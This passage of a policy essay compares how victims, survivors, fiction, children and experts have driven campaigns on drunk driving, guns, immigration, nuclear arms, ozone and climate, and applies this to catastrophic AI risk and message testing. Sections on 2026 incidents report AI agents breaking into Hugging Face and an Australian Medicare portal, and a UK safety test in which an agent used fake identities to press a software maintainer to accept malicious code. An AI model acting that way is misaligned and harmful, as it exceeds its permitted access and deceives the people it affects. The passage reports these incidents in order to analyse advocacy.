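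John Cornyn, the Texas Republican who negotiated the Act, promised that it put no new restrictions on law-abiding gun owners, but activists at his state party's convention booed him. Even so, 15 Republican senators voted for it, compared with four who voted for background checks in 2013. The victims in Uvalde were no more sympathetic than those in Newtown, but the bill placed fewer demands on gun owners. Nine more years of school shootings may also have weakened some of the resistance.

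Gun control had victims as messengers long before either massacre. In *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change*, Nathanson (1999) compares the American campaigns against guns and smoking and notes that a Republican businessman whose son had been shot dead founded one of the main gun-control groups in the mid-1970s. Gunmen killed John Lennon in 1980 and wounded President Reagan and the Pope in 1981, but the next federal gun law, in 1986, loosened controls.

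Congress tightened controls only in 1993, when it passed the Brady bill on handgun purchases. The bill was named after Reagan's press secretary, James Brady, who had been badly wounded beside him, but activists and outside observers gave much of the credit for its passage to the police. Police organisations had quarrelled with the NRA over armour-piercing bullets and plastic guns, and had begun their own lobbying. One activist told Nathanson's researchers that nobody had cared when "liberal preachers" talked about guns, but that people started caring when a local policeman did. Conservatives already trusted the police, and would listen to officers who had not lost anyone.

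### Families of people killed by unauthorised immigrants

On immigration, Republicans are usually the ones who stand beside bereaved families. In February 2024 José Ibarra, a Venezuelan who had entered the country illegally, killed Laken Riley, a 22-year-old nursing student, in Georgia. Police had earlier cited him for shoplifting. The Laken Riley Act, which President Trump signed in January 2025, requires the federal government to detain unauthorised immigrants arrested for or charged with theft or certain other crimes. It also lets state attorneys general sue the federal government over how it enforces immigration law.

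Republicans argued that the Act would have kept Ibarra in detention and Riley alive. Most Democrats objected that it would lock up people who had been accused but not convicted, and that it would fill detention centres with shoplifters, taking space needed for dangerous people. The Senate passed it by 64 votes to 35 and the House by 263 to 156. Every Republican who voted supported it, as did 12 Democratic senators and 46 House Democrats. That is a lot of Democratic support for a Republican-backed immigration bill, though about three quarters of Democrats still voted no.

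Riley's mother supported the Act and came to the signing, but her father had told NBC in 2024 that he thought people were using his daughter's death for political ends. In 2018, after an unauthorised immigrant killed Mollie Tibbetts, a student in Iowa, her father Rob publicly asked politicians not to use her death to promote views that she had rejected.

Few Democrats in Congress spoke unkindly of Riley's mother, just as few Republican senators criticised the Newtown parents. Each party objected instead to the proposed remedy and to the politicians on the other side who had taken up the family's cause. The claim that nobody can attack such messengers may well be right about personal attacks by elected politicians, but it gives a campaigner little help in predicting how those politicians will vote.

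### Movements that nobody opposes

The sociologists John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson offered an explanation in 1992, drawing on the groups that fought drunk driving. They distinguished consensus movements from conflict movements. A consensus movement has wide support for its goals and little or no organised opposition in the community where it works. A conflict movement, such as the labour movement or either side of the abortion dispute, faces organised opponents who expect to lose something if it wins.

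A consensus movement can grow quickly through existing institutions. Churches, schools and service clubs lend it their halls and members, officials give it grants, and broadcasters give it airtime, because nobody will complain. MADD had such help from the federal road safety agency and broadcasters. A gun-control group that asked these institutions for the same help would have divided their members.

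A movement can have wide public support and still not be a consensus movement. According to Brookings, nine in ten Americans favoured background checks, but the remaining tenth had the NRA's backing. Nathanson, following the political scientist Robert Spitzer, attributes the NRA's power to a highly motivated mass membership that it can mobilise at the right moment. The Newtown parents had therefore joined a conflict movement under McCarthy and Wolfson's definition, because they faced organised opposition.

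In the same year Schwartz and Paul, in *Resource Mobilization Versus the Mobilization of People*, replied that consensus movements "cannot be instruments of social change". On this view, the support that such movements win easily also limits them, because institutions that back an inoffensive cause will withdraw once it becomes controversial. The movements therefore learn to ask for little, and they give their supporters little reason to make sacrifices. Nathanson quotes an activist from an earlier study who said that education work alone rarely holds people for long and that "What draws people in" is "the contest over power".

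Nathanson objects that conflict may help a movement recruit without helping it change anything. She also cites the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, who expected that strong opposition would stop a movement from building on its victories.

The history of drunk driving counts against the strong form of Schwartz and Paul's claim, since states passed hundreds of laws and the alcohol-related share of road deaths fell. A milder version fits fairly well, because MADD struggled once it took on alcohol taxes, and KOSA's duty of care has still not passed. Consensus movements can apparently change things as long as the burden falls on people whom no powerful group wants to defend.

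### Which came first, the victims or the agreement

The causation may run in reverse. Bipartisan agreement may have come first and protected the parents leading the campaign from political attack, rather than resulting from their work.

The history of drunk driving gives some support to each reading. Drunk drivers with earlier convictions had been killing American children for decades before 1980, as Lerner points out, and the grief of the victims' parents had produced no national movement. Something else had to change, and the alliance of liberals and anti-drug conservatives is one candidate. Yet at a traffic safety conference in 1980, Lightner described a thirteen-year-old killed by a drunk driver and ended with "That girl was my daughter." By her account, reporters ran out of the hall to call their photographers. Few people had treated drunk driving as urgent before she spoke, though hardly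 anyone had favoured it.

Comparing different requests made on behalf of roughly the same victims separates the two explanations better. Families bereaved by opioids supported both the 2016 treatment bill and the 2025 fentanyl penalties, but only the penalties met much opposition. In April 2013, after meeting the Newtown families, 68 senators were willing to debate guns, but only 55, counting Reid, favoured the amendment. If grief itself created agreement, it should have done so for both requests in each case.

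These comparisons are rough, because the fentanyl vote came nine years after the treatment vote, in a more divided Congress, and a vote to hold a debate is easier to win than a vote for a law. Still, they suggest that victims are better at getting an issue onto the agenda than at changing which side a politician takes. Where there is already agreement, getting the issue onto the agenda may be all a campaign needs.

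### Conditions for a shield

Five conditions seem to help explain when a bereaved messenger's cause stays out of party conflict. The table shows how they apply to the campaigns discussed so far.

| | Drunk driving | Opioids | Children online | Guns | Immigration crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people agree on what caused the harm? | Yes | Mostly on the drug, less on who is to blame | Companies dispute it | No | On the killer, but not on immigration policy |
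| Do losses fall in both parties' constituencies? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but in small numbers |
| Do people see the victim as blameless? | Yes, for those who campaigned | Depends on the victim | Mostly | Yes for schoolchildren, less so for many others | Yes |
| Does the remedy threaten a group central to one party? | No | Not treatment; long sentences divide Democrats | Not clearly | Yes, gun owners | Yes, immigrants and their families |
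| Does one party already own the issue? | No | Not at first | No | Yes, Democrats | Yes, Republicans |
| How did Congress vote? | With broad support | Nearly unanimously on treatment | Nearly unanimously on deepfakes, less so on KOSA's successor | By party in 2013, less so in 2022 | Mostly by party |

Victims' blamelessness does not explain why some causes are partisan and others are not. Laken Riley and the children killed at Sandy Hook were as blameless as anyone in the table, and more so than many people who died of overdoses. But blamelessness does affect which victims campaigns present. Nathanson notes that campaigners talk about children, although most gun deaths are suicides or killings of young Black men in cities, and that one medical article even counted murdered nineteen-year-olds as children.

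The last two conditions match the voting record best, but they are hard to tell apart, since a party often owns an issue because the remedy threatens its opponents' supporters. The threat to a central group looks more important. Democrats owned gun control as much in 2022 as in 2013, but more Republicans voted for the 2022 bill, which did not affect most gun owners.

The five conditions were drawn from five cases and will fit those cases, so it helps to test them on another, smoking. By 1970, 70 per cent of Americans agreed that smoking caused lung cancer, up from 41 per cent in 1954. Smokers died in every state. In 1971 a group called GASP began describing nonsmokers as "involuntary victims of tobacco smoke", which gave the campaign victims who had not chosen the risk. Nathanson observes that GASP's case appealed to liberals who cared about the environment and to conservatives who believed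 in personal responsibility for health.

But the remedy threatened tobacco growers, who were important to the Southern Democrats in charge of key committees. Congress kept tobacco out of five regulatory laws between 1966 and 1976. Campaigners did much better with states and towns, where the industry had less influence. Later the South began electing Republicans, and Northern Democrats, who had little reason to protect tobacco, took over the committee chairs. Growers were no longer central to the majority party, and in the 1990s a Democratic president felt free to attack smoking openly. The case supports the condition about threatened groups, even though almost none of the victims were publicly identified.

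### Where catastrophic AI risk stands

If an AI system killed many people tomorrow, the dead would probably come from both parties' constituencies, and hardly anyone would blame them for their deaths. Catastrophic AI risk would therefore easily meet two of the conditions, but those two did the least to keep guns and immigration out of party conflict.

Catastrophic AI risk does not meet the condition about cause. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how one would happen, and no disaster has settled the matter. Campaigners can take some comfort from Nathanson's history of smoking, because the public accepted that other people's smoke was dangerous well before the scientific evidence was strong. She thinks people need less proof before they reject a risk that others impose on them. But by then the public already knew that cigarettes killed smokers, and nobody has comparable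 knowledge about superintelligent machines.

AI companies look more like cigarette manufacturers than like the NRA. They have a lot of money but few supporters who would turn up at a town meeting. According to Nathanson, smokers' rights groups were never much more than cover for the tobacco industry. A law requiring companies to test their most powerful models would take nothing away from ordinary chatbot users. But a halt to AI development might anger investors, workers who rely on it, and politicians who fear that China would get ahead.

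Meyer and Staggenborg expected a movement's opponents to form a lasting countermovement if they could present the dispute as one about larger values. Tobacco companies tried this with smokers' rights and failed, while the NRA succeeded with the Second Amendment. Opponents of AI rules could try several values, including free speech, national strength and economic freedom, all of which appeal to voters who don't care about the companies.

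Concern about AI does not yet divide voters by party. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Gallup found the same year that about four in five Americans, including large majorities in both parties, wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. These questions were not about extinction, and voters who are equally concerned may have different worries, such as censorship or lost jobs. Broad support also does not guarantee legislation, since background checks for gun buyers were even more popular and still failed.

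Pew also found that 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. That gap probably reflects who was president more than anything about AI, and it could reverse after an election. But such a gap can still make an issue partisan, because voters who trust the president may come to hear a demand for new rules as an attack on him. If that happens before the first large AI disaster, the bereaved families may get a sympathetic hearing from everyone but votes mainly from one side, as the Newtown parents did.

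## Substitutes for victims when the harm lies in the future

Campaigners against nuclear war, ozone loss and climate change also had to ask for action before most of the harm had happened. Instead of future victims, they presented survivors of smaller disasters, fictional characters, children who would live to see the harm, and scientists who predicted it. Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk have begun to try all four approaches.

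### Survivors of a smaller disaster

The atomic bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed about 120,000 people, and roughly as many died later of burns and radiation. Some 650,000 people survived, according to *Nihon Hidankyo*, the Nobel Prize website's page on the survivors' main association. The survivors, called hibakusha in Japanese, have spent decades describing what a nuclear war would do to other people.

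The Norwegian Nobel Committee (2024) gave the association its Peace Prize and said the survivors had contributed greatly to the "nuclear taboo", the belief that using nuclear weapons is morally unacceptable. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, provides some evidence of what their testimony adds. Americans who imagined a nuclear war mostly pictured ruined buildings and total destruction in the abstract, while survivors talked almost entirely about human misery.

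It took a long time for many people to hear the survivors. American occupation authorities censored reports of the bombs' effects, and the survivors formed a national association only in 1956, two years after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Even in the 1980s, according to Fiske, the typical American still believed that the bombings had been necessary and proper, while rejecting any further use of such weapons. People can evidently believe survivors' accounts of what a bomb does without sharing their view of whether it should have been dropped.

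The taboo may be weaker than the Committee hoped. In a survey that the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers. Fear of retaliation has also given governments a selfish reason not to use the weapons. It is therefore hard to say how much the survivors achieved, though few people doubt that they made the danger easier to picture.

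No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there are no survivors. The nearest equivalents are the organisations that were broken into during 2026 by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its Claude models had gained access to three more organisations during security tests. In Australia, another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, while researching spending on medicine.

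The Australian case shows that such a victim may have little to say. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Australians had already experienced much worse breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists a 2022 breach at the phone company Optus that affected 9.5 million customers, about 40 per cent of the population, and one at a prescription service that exposed the health information of 12.9 million people.

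A breached organisation also has reasons to play down what happened, because it wants people to keep trusting it with their data. Marles quickly assured the public that Medicare itself had not been compromised. A breached organisation usually shares some of the blame, too. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angry that OpenAI had taken until 10 September to report the 18 June breach, but he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra. Attention had shifted from the AI agent to the officials, and it could hardly have shifted in the same way to the mother of a child killed on her way to a carnival.

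Hugging Face had more to complain about, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, complained in public. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that he asked OpenAI to release full records to independent researchers and to devote $100 million of computing resources to strengthening his users' defences. These requests were reasonable, but Delangue runs a business in the same industry as OpenAI, so anyone who wanted to discount them could call them a negotiation between two companies. Megan Garcia had no comparable business interest when she spoke about her son.

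The closest thing to an individual victim is a software maintainer, the person who decides what code goes into a shared project. In July, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people outside the test, and one agent used several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, according to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026). A maintainer who spots a fraud and rejects it makes an appealing character, but an opponent of new rules could use the same story to argue that people are already coping.

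The breaches also differ from Hiroshima in that they don't resemble the catastrophe campaigners want to prevent. A nuclear war would burn and irradiate people as the bombs did in 1945, only in far greater numbers, so people can understand the danger from a survivor's account without an expert to explain it. To connect the loss of a list of file names to human extinction, a campaigner has to argue about what more capable agents might do, and she needs an expert for that. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, took his headline from OpenAI's own description of the breach, which is apt because a warning shot injures nobody.

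### Imagined victims

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about families in and around Kansas City before and after a nuclear attack. More than 80 million Americans watched. The film's fictional characters had the names, faces and jobs that identified victims usually bring to a campaign.

Many people on both sides expected *The Day After* to change opinion on the arms race. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports a telephone survey of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Views on weapons and nuclear war did not shift. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose arms policies the film's admirers mostly opposed. Fiske cites over a dozen studies of the film, conducted minutes to months after the broadcast, and none found an effect on policy preferences.

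The film did make people gloomier. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989), the fullest account, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought themselves less likely to survive a nuclear war, were less keen to survive one, and felt less able to do anything to prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

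Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak took this as a sign that the publicity contributed to the film's impact, and they may well be right. But every group had been exposed to the publicity, so they could not rule out the effect of other news. Soviet negotiators walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which might have depressed people whether or not they had seen the film. The finding about helplessness is also less secure than the rest, because Fiske had earlier concluded from the available studies that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense that they could influence war and peace.

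Viewers did little to act on their intentions. They called antinuclear groups, mainly for information, but did not send large numbers of letters to Congress or the White House. The extra attention to nuclear war faded within weeks. So although Trippenbach and colleagues credit the film with moving opinion, it increased people's dread without changing their views on policy.

One reason may be that public opinion had little room to change. About 77 per cent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, and the film recommended no policy. According to Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis, the public's expectation of nuclear war had also peaked in 1982, so the film reached an audience whose fear was already declining.

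The film may have mattered more to Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Another of those events was a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparation for a real attack, so nobody can say how much the film did by itself. In the same diary entry, Reagan concluded that America needed a strong deterrent, which he already believed.

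Fiction is also easy to attack, because nobody has to show a film character the courtesy that politicians show a bereaved mother. Weigel (1987), a conservative writer, listed *The Day After* as an example of "the politics of fear".

A newer approach makes the audience the imagined victims. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that helps people write stories about how a future event would affect their own lives. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. The system then writes an opening, works out what might happen next, and offers short phrases as they type, which they can accept or ignore. Participants finish their stories after six or seven minutes.

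The researchers tested the system in two experiments, neither about AI risk. In the first, with 1,007 participants, some people used the system to write a personal story about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 participants, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, some participants instead read a vignette, a short scene written by an expert on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then said how close the risk felt to their own lives and what they thought about policy. The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations.

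| | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against the vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Writing a story made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it raised support for satellite security much more than support for science funding. A randomly chosen story writer would support satellite security more strongly than a randomly chosen vignette reader about 65% of the time. For science funding, the figure is about 55%.

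Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose because people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and people's ideology predicted their views on it better. In the science experiment, attitudes shifted by 0.32 standard deviations against the vignette among people who knew little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest. But some of the difference could come from the questions, which the researchers changed between the experiments. The first experiment had only two questions on attitudes, one of which asked how much American science had benefited the participant.

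These results fit Trippenbach and colleagues' point about dangers that people can't relate to their own lives. A participant who imagined her bank card failing in a shop had no victim to pity but still became more willing to spend money on satellites. A personal connection may therefore replace a victim, at least for a subject that few people have firm views on.

It is unclear which of the two subjects catastrophic AI risk resembles. AI is constantly in the news, but most people have probably thought little about how it could kill them. Believability would also be a problem. Even the satellite story struck one participant as "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and implausibility was the most common complaint in that experiment. Some participants became so absorbed in their own difficulties that they overlooked the policy, much as viewers of episodic news do. Finally, people can write about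 how they would cope without navigation or card payments, but human extinction would leave them little to write about because they would not survive it.

All of these answers came immediately after the writing, so they can't show whether the stories' effects last longer than those of *The Day After*, which faded within weeks.

### Children who will live to see it

Children can speak for the future with some authority because they expect to live in it. They can also supply evidence of harm that has already begun. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis started asking parents for their children's baby teeth to test for strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests that reached children through milk and settled in their bones and teeth. They eventually collected about 300,000 teeth. The first results, in 1961, showed that the amount of strontium-90 in the teeth was rising.

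Nobody could say which of these children would get cancer, so they remained statistical victims. But a parent could learn that the tests had left something in the bodies of children like hers. In 1963 the Senate voted 80 to 19 to approve a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, with 25 of the 33 Republicans in favour. The treaty had other causes besides the teeth. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before, and the treaty still allowed underground tests, so neither had to give up much.

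The young people who have sued over climate change have had less success. In 2015, 21 plaintiffs aged between 8 and 19 brought *Juliana v. United States*, arguing that the federal government had violated their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels. Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiffs can show injuries of their own, so the case in effect required identified victims. One boy had repeatedly fled floods at his home on the Florida coast, and a girl said that water shortages had forced her to leave the Navajo reservation. In 2020 an appeals court accepted that some plaintiffs had suffered concrete injuries, but ruled two to one that judges had no power to order the sweeping remedy the plaintiffs wanted. The case ended in 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

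Sixteen young people in Montana did better, because their state's constitution guarantees "a clean and healthful environment". In *Held v. Montana*, a judge ruled in 2023 that the state could not bar its agencies from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects. The state's supreme court upheld the decision six to one the next year. A spokeswoman for the Republican attorney general called the trial a "publicity stunt" and blamed the judge and the plaintiffs' lawyers but not the young plaintiffs, just as Rand Paul had blamed Obama and not the Newtown parents. The Republican-controlled legislature then passed bills limiting what such reviews could be used for.

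Neither case visibly brought the parties closer together. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 78 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country, and Congress passed a large climate law that year without a single Republican vote. Youth did not always prevent personal attacks. In 2019 President Trump told Greta Thunberg, a sixteen-year-old Swedish climate campaigner, to work on her "Anger Management problem". She had not lost anyone, and she was asking for changes that his supporters strongly opposed.

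Campaigners on AI risk have used children in a similar way, though more often the parents speak. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, described the grief of seeing a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she would not get a chance to grow up. John Sherman, a former journalist who hosts the podcast *For Humanity*, speaks as a father who fears for his children. Young people have their own organisation, Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded when she was fifteen. Encode co-sponsored a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, but the state's Democratic governor vetoed it.

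A frightened parent is in a weaker position than a bereaved one, because her opponents have children too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, became a father in 2025. The parent of a child with an incurable disease may want AI research to go faster, and has as much right to be heard as Sherman. The plaintiffs in *Juliana* could point to flooded homes, and the St Louis scientists could point to strontium in a tooth. A parent who fears extinction can only offer a prediction, and listeners will want to know why they should believe it.

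### Experts who warn in advance

The campaign to save the ozone layer is the best precedent for campaigning without identifiable victims. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and break apart in sunlight, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground, and more people would get skin cancer. No doctor could identify a patient whose cancer had been caused by CFCs.

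DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, demanded better evidence, and one aerosol executive suggested that the KGB was behind the scientists' criticism. The US government still banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. Further controls stalled until 1985, when British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

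In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC production by the end of the century. Reagan's interior secretary had reportedly proposed that Americans wear hats and sunglasses instead. But Reagan, who had a skin cancer removed from his nose in 1985, backed the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988. The Antarctic ozone hole had alarmed people, but its cause was still in dispute when governments signed, and the measurements that settled it came out about two weeks later. Outside Antarctica, the case for the treaty still rested mainly on forecasts.

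AI researchers who warn of catastrophe are asking for similar trust. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns in public. One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly.

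Critics have accused such people of self-interest. A company that calls its product dangerous is also saying that it is powerful, and strict rules may be easier for a rich firm to follow than for a new competitor. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, openly available models. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were similarly accused of fearmongering in 2026 after they disclosed what their agents had done.

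The charge of self-interest has some force against a company that wants to sell the model it is warning about, but much less against people who stand to lose money by speaking. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he believed that refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, and he kept the shares. The Decoder also points out that the accusation is harder to make against AISI, which belongs to the British government and has nothing to sell. An institute whose job is to look for dangers has some reason to find them, but so do fire inspectors. Many of those who dismiss the risk also have a financial interest, because they hold shares in AI companies.

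Kokotajlo's sacrifice gives him a little of the bereaved parents' credibility, because it makes his sincerity hard to doubt. It does not show that he was right, and other experts can dispute his claims. Several eminent computer scientists have contradicted Hinton, and reporters who want balance can always find one to quote. People who speak from loss are harder to challenge than people who speak from expertise, but their authority covers only what has already happened, so only experts can say anything useful about a catastrophe that would be the first of its kind.

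Experts also lose authority when they seem to be campaigning. In autumn 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan publicised the theory of nuclear winter, which held that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. He described it in a popular magazine some weeks before the scientific paper came out. Weigel later called it a "scare" and an example of the politicisation of science. People expect a mother to go to the press early, but a scientist who does so gives opponents a reason to question the science.

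### What the ozone agreement proves

The ozone agreement shows that a cause can succeed without victims whom anyone can name. It faced a large industry, yet not one senator voted against it. Respected scientists are not enough on their own, however. In June 1988, three months after the ozone vote, the climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. He had similar standing to the ozone scientists and described harm to similarly distant victims. But in 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from new limits.

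The most important difference was probably the cost. The US government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them among people not yet born. Few voters would notice a new gas in their refrigerators. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes and had endorsed international limits in 1986. Giving up coal and oil would have affected nearly everyone, and some states and companies far more than others.

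Measured damage seems to have mattered too, but perhaps only once the remedy became harder. Switching from spray cans to pumps and roll-ons was so cheap that a prediction of damage was enough in 1978. Limits on refrigeration and industry came only after the Antarctic measurements, although we can't tell from one case whether they would have come anyway. Measured damage alone does not bring agreement. The evidence of warming has grown much stronger since 1988, yet the parties have moved further apart on climate.

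If the same pattern holds for AI, warnings from experts could be enough to make tests of the most powerful models mandatory, but a halt to development would require much more evidence.

The agent incidents of 2026 may be more useful as a substitute for victims than as a source of witnesses. The maintainer in the British test suffered no harm that would move a senator, but the agent had tried to deceive a real person without anyone telling it to. AISI said that such behaviour had been "largely theoretical" until recently, according to Help Net Security. The Antarctic instruments likewise provided an observation of something that experts had only predicted. However, AISI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and agents went beyond the limits of the test in only 10 of its 122 runs. The Antarctic instruments also measured the ozone itself, whereas a tendency to deceive under test conditions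 is several disputed steps away from a catastrophe.

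## Which AI harms move the public in message tests

Campaigners for stricter AI rules can talk about lost jobs, lonely teenagers, new weapons or human extinction. Several groups have tested which of these subjects makes people most willing to act, usually by showing them a sentence or short text and asking what they would do. Two of the tests ranked extinction against a range of other harms, and it came last in both. A different harm came first in each, and neither test compared an identified victim with a statistical one.

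### Ranking messages against one another

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

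Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. Suppose a woman sees four messages, about jobs, children, a bioweapon and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Her two choices rank five of the six possible pairs, because jobs beats the other three and both children and the bioweapon beat extinction. Later questions can rank the remaining pair, children and the bioweapon. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best. A message picked as best 40 times and as worst 10 times scores 30.

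The method stops people from giving every message a high mark, as they often do when they rate messages one by one. But respondents have to pick a best and a worst message from each set of four, even if all four would move them to act or none would. Extinction's low score therefore shows that other messages were more persuasive, but not how many people the extinction messages would have moved on their own.

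Messages about jobs did best in the American test, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk did worst. All three messages about children scored about equally well, so the theme's success did not depend on any single message. Respondents over 65 were especially responsive to the messages about jobs and children, and people without children ranked the messages about children second. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

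Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and better than those about extinction. This complicates the usual reading of the test, because both are catastrophic AI risks. The weapons messages appealed mostly to the oldest respondents and to people who voted for Trump. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about world security raised the score. Still, a campaigner who wants Republican support for rules on catastrophic risk could reasonably start with weapons.

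Telling a story did not help. The mental health messages scored poorly on average, largely because of one written in a user's voice: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two averaged about zero, meaning people picked them as best and as worst about equally often. For jobs and children, plain statements of risk did better than vivid storytelling or appeals to what other people think. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that a message's theme matters more than its presentation.

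That seems right for jobs and children, but the mental health result is evidence against it, because one sentence lowered the result for the whole theme. With only three messages per theme, it is hard to tell a weak theme from a weak sentence. The therapist message is also barely a story. It gives no name or age, little happens in it, and it is as short as a slogan. Its failure does not show that Megan Garcia should talk less about Sewell.

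Jobs may also be a less useful theme than their first-place ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about work but seldom connected a threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should mobilise the public through everyday harms, in the hope that the resulting laws will later cover catastrophic ones, and they present the test as validation of that view. The ranking may still be right, but it would be more convincing if researchers who don't advocate this strategy found the same result.

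### Reading about one harm at a time

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, has provided a partial check. In a March 2026 trial, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so any difference in willingness between them is probably due to what they read. Social Change Lab also preregistered the trial, recording its plans before it had any results.

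Extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of all the harms. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures the harms against each other, and that the 14 does not mean 14 per cent of people were willing to act.

The Lab had earlier sought crowdfunding for research of this kind. Its request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, proposed testing eight conditions on separate groups of participants and measuring actions, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions. If the British trial kept to eight groups, each had about 430 people. A trial with groups of that size can reliably detect a gap of about eight percentage points in petition signing, but would often miss a smaller one. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is therefore more trustworthy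 than the order of the harms in the middle.

Extinction did poorly in both the British and American tests, even though they used different methods. This is the best evidence that extinction is a poor opening for a mass campaign. The tests' other results match less well. Jobs won in America but came well behind the environment in Britain. The American test did not include the environment among its six themes.

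The Lab's staff also have a background in campaigning. Its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. A sceptic might link this background to the fact that environmental harms came first. Random assignment and preregistration make it harder for a researcher's hopes to affect the result, but someone still has to write the texts, and a researcher may write more persuasively about a subject they know well.

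More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This makes the trial more informative than a survey asking people what they would do, but the total combines readers of every text, so it does not show which harm led people to sign. British people may also have needed little persuading. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, reports that the public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation and has already formed strong views. If so, the trial mainly tested what gets people to act on an opinion they already hold.

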